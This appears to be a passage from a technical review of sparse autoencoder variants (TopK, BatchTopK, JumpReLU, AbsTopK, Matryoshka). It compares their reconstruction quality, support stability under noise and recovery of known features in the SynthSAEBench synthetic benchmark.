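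| Noise (standard deviation) | TopK: variance explained, overlap | BatchTopK: variance explained, overlap | JumpReLU: variance explained, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.900, 1 | 0.951, 1 | 0.921, 1 |
| 0.050 | 0.749, 0.29 | 0.769, 0.21 | 0.785, 0.71 |
| 0.135 | 0.611, 0.17 | 0.623, 0.13 | 0.707, 0.72 |

Two random supports of 256 latents would have an overlap of about 0.07. TopK's overlap is close to this because many pre-activations are nearly tied at the cutoff. In a TopK SAE trained without noise, the median gap between the 256th and 257th largest pre-activations was 0.0001, and the smallest noise tested was about 500 times larger.

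The large advantage of JumpReLU in this test doesn't carry over fully to ordinary SAEs. The noisy TopK encoder ranks latents by absolute value, so noise alone can bring a latent that the encoder had set to zero into the support. In one model with noise of 0.22, such latents made up 24% of the support. A JumpReLU threshold well above the noise can keep them out. Ordinary SAEs add no noise, and when two weak, nearly tied latents trade places, the reconstruction changes little.

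Across the six noise levels, TopK and BatchTopK reconstructed better when their supports were more stable. For JumpReLU, Baker and Li compared seven levels at which the average number of active latents stayed between 240 and 320. As the noise decreased across these levels, the variance explained rose from 0.679 to 0.785, while the overlap stayed between 0.708 and 0.724. The correlation was −0.55, but with seven points and such a narrow range of overlaps, its sign means little. Reconstruction can therefore improve a lot while the stability of the support hardly changes. At higher noise, JumpReLU's average fell as low as 122 active latents against a target of 256, because a penalty, unlike a fixed limit, does not set the number directly. All of these results come from one layer of a very small model, with half as many active latents as dimensions.

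### Signed and nonnegative TopK

The comparisons so far keep z ≥ 0 and vary the penalty. Zhu and colleagues test the nonnegativity constraint itself by comparing TopK with AbsTopK, which also allows at most k nonzero latents but lets them be negative. They report that AbsTopK reconstructs activations more faithfully and does better overall on seven probing and steering tasks across four language models. In one example, an AbsTopK latent is positive on the word "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. Their comparison of AbsTopK with JumpReLU is harder to interpret because the two differ in both the sign constraint and how they produce sparsity.

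AbsTopK should reconstruct better than TopK whether or not concepts have opposites. Every nonnegative code with k active latents is also a permitted signed code, so for the same dictionary the best signed code can't be worse. A nonnegative code needs the doubled dictionary [D, −D] to match a signed one, so with the same number of atoms m, AbsTopK has twice as many directions to choose from. A TopK SAE with 2m latents would be a useful control. If it reconstructed equally well, the remaining argument for signed codes would be that they represent two opposite directions as one axis.

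This labelling can help with pairs like "man" and "woman". But a signed latent can also join two unrelated concepts that rarely occur together, if their directions happen to be roughly opposite. Reconstruction error doesn't show whether a latent is a meaningful axis or an accidental pairing, so the evidence has to come from probing, steering and direct inspection.

### Reconstruction and the true features

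Gao and colleagues point out that a lower error at equal sparsity isn't always better. With k = 1 and unlimited latents, an SAE could place atoms densely throughout the space and reconstruct every input almost perfectly without learning anything about the space's structure. In the earlier experiments with a wrong number of active latents, mixtures of features reconstructed better than the features themselves, which is a milder form of the same problem.

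In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active per input. Some features are correlated, and two thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only with its more general parent. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples, using five random seeds for each setting, and adjusted the penalties of the ℓ1 and JumpReLU SAEs to match the average numbers of active latents in the others. They measured recovery by the cosine similarity between atoms and true features, matched one to one, and by how accurately each latent detects its closest feature (F1).

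Matching pursuit SAEs, which select latents one after another, explained the most variance but did poorly on both measures of feature recovery. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions so that features overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the inputs better but recovered the features worse, apparently because they used accidental overlaps between features to fit the inputs.

Matryoshka SAEs showed the opposite pattern, with poor reconstruction and the best recovery. They use the BatchTopK activation, but their loss also trains the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents to reconstruct the input without the rest. Their activation therefore has the same penalty as a plain BatchTopK SAE's, so the difference in recovery comes from the loss.

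JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed almost identically, with practically equal F1 scores at averages of 20 and 25 active latents. This fits the correspondence, because a shared budget in a large batch acts like an ℓ0 penalty with a common weight. The data may also have made the match closer than usual. The average strength of an active feature varies only between 4 and 5 before the adjustments for hierarchy, so JumpReLU gains little from learning a separate threshold for each latent.

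The best SAE reached an F1 score of about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. A linear classifier is active on a half-space, just as a JumpReLU latent is, so the shape of the receptive fields can't explain this gap. Unlike the clusters in the plane, these features could be detected well by the one-step encoder with the right weights. With four features for every latent, however, atoms that mix features can reduce the error, so minimizing it can lead to other weights.

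When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary much more, the ℓ1 SAE's atoms matched the true features better than those of any other SAE, although detection got worse for all of them. They don't know why the ℓ1 SAE's atoms matched best. One possibility is that with such varied strengths, a single strong feature often dominates an input, which then points almost exactly along that feature. The ℓ1 penalty favours atoms that lie close to the inputs, so in this case it would favour atoms that match the true features.
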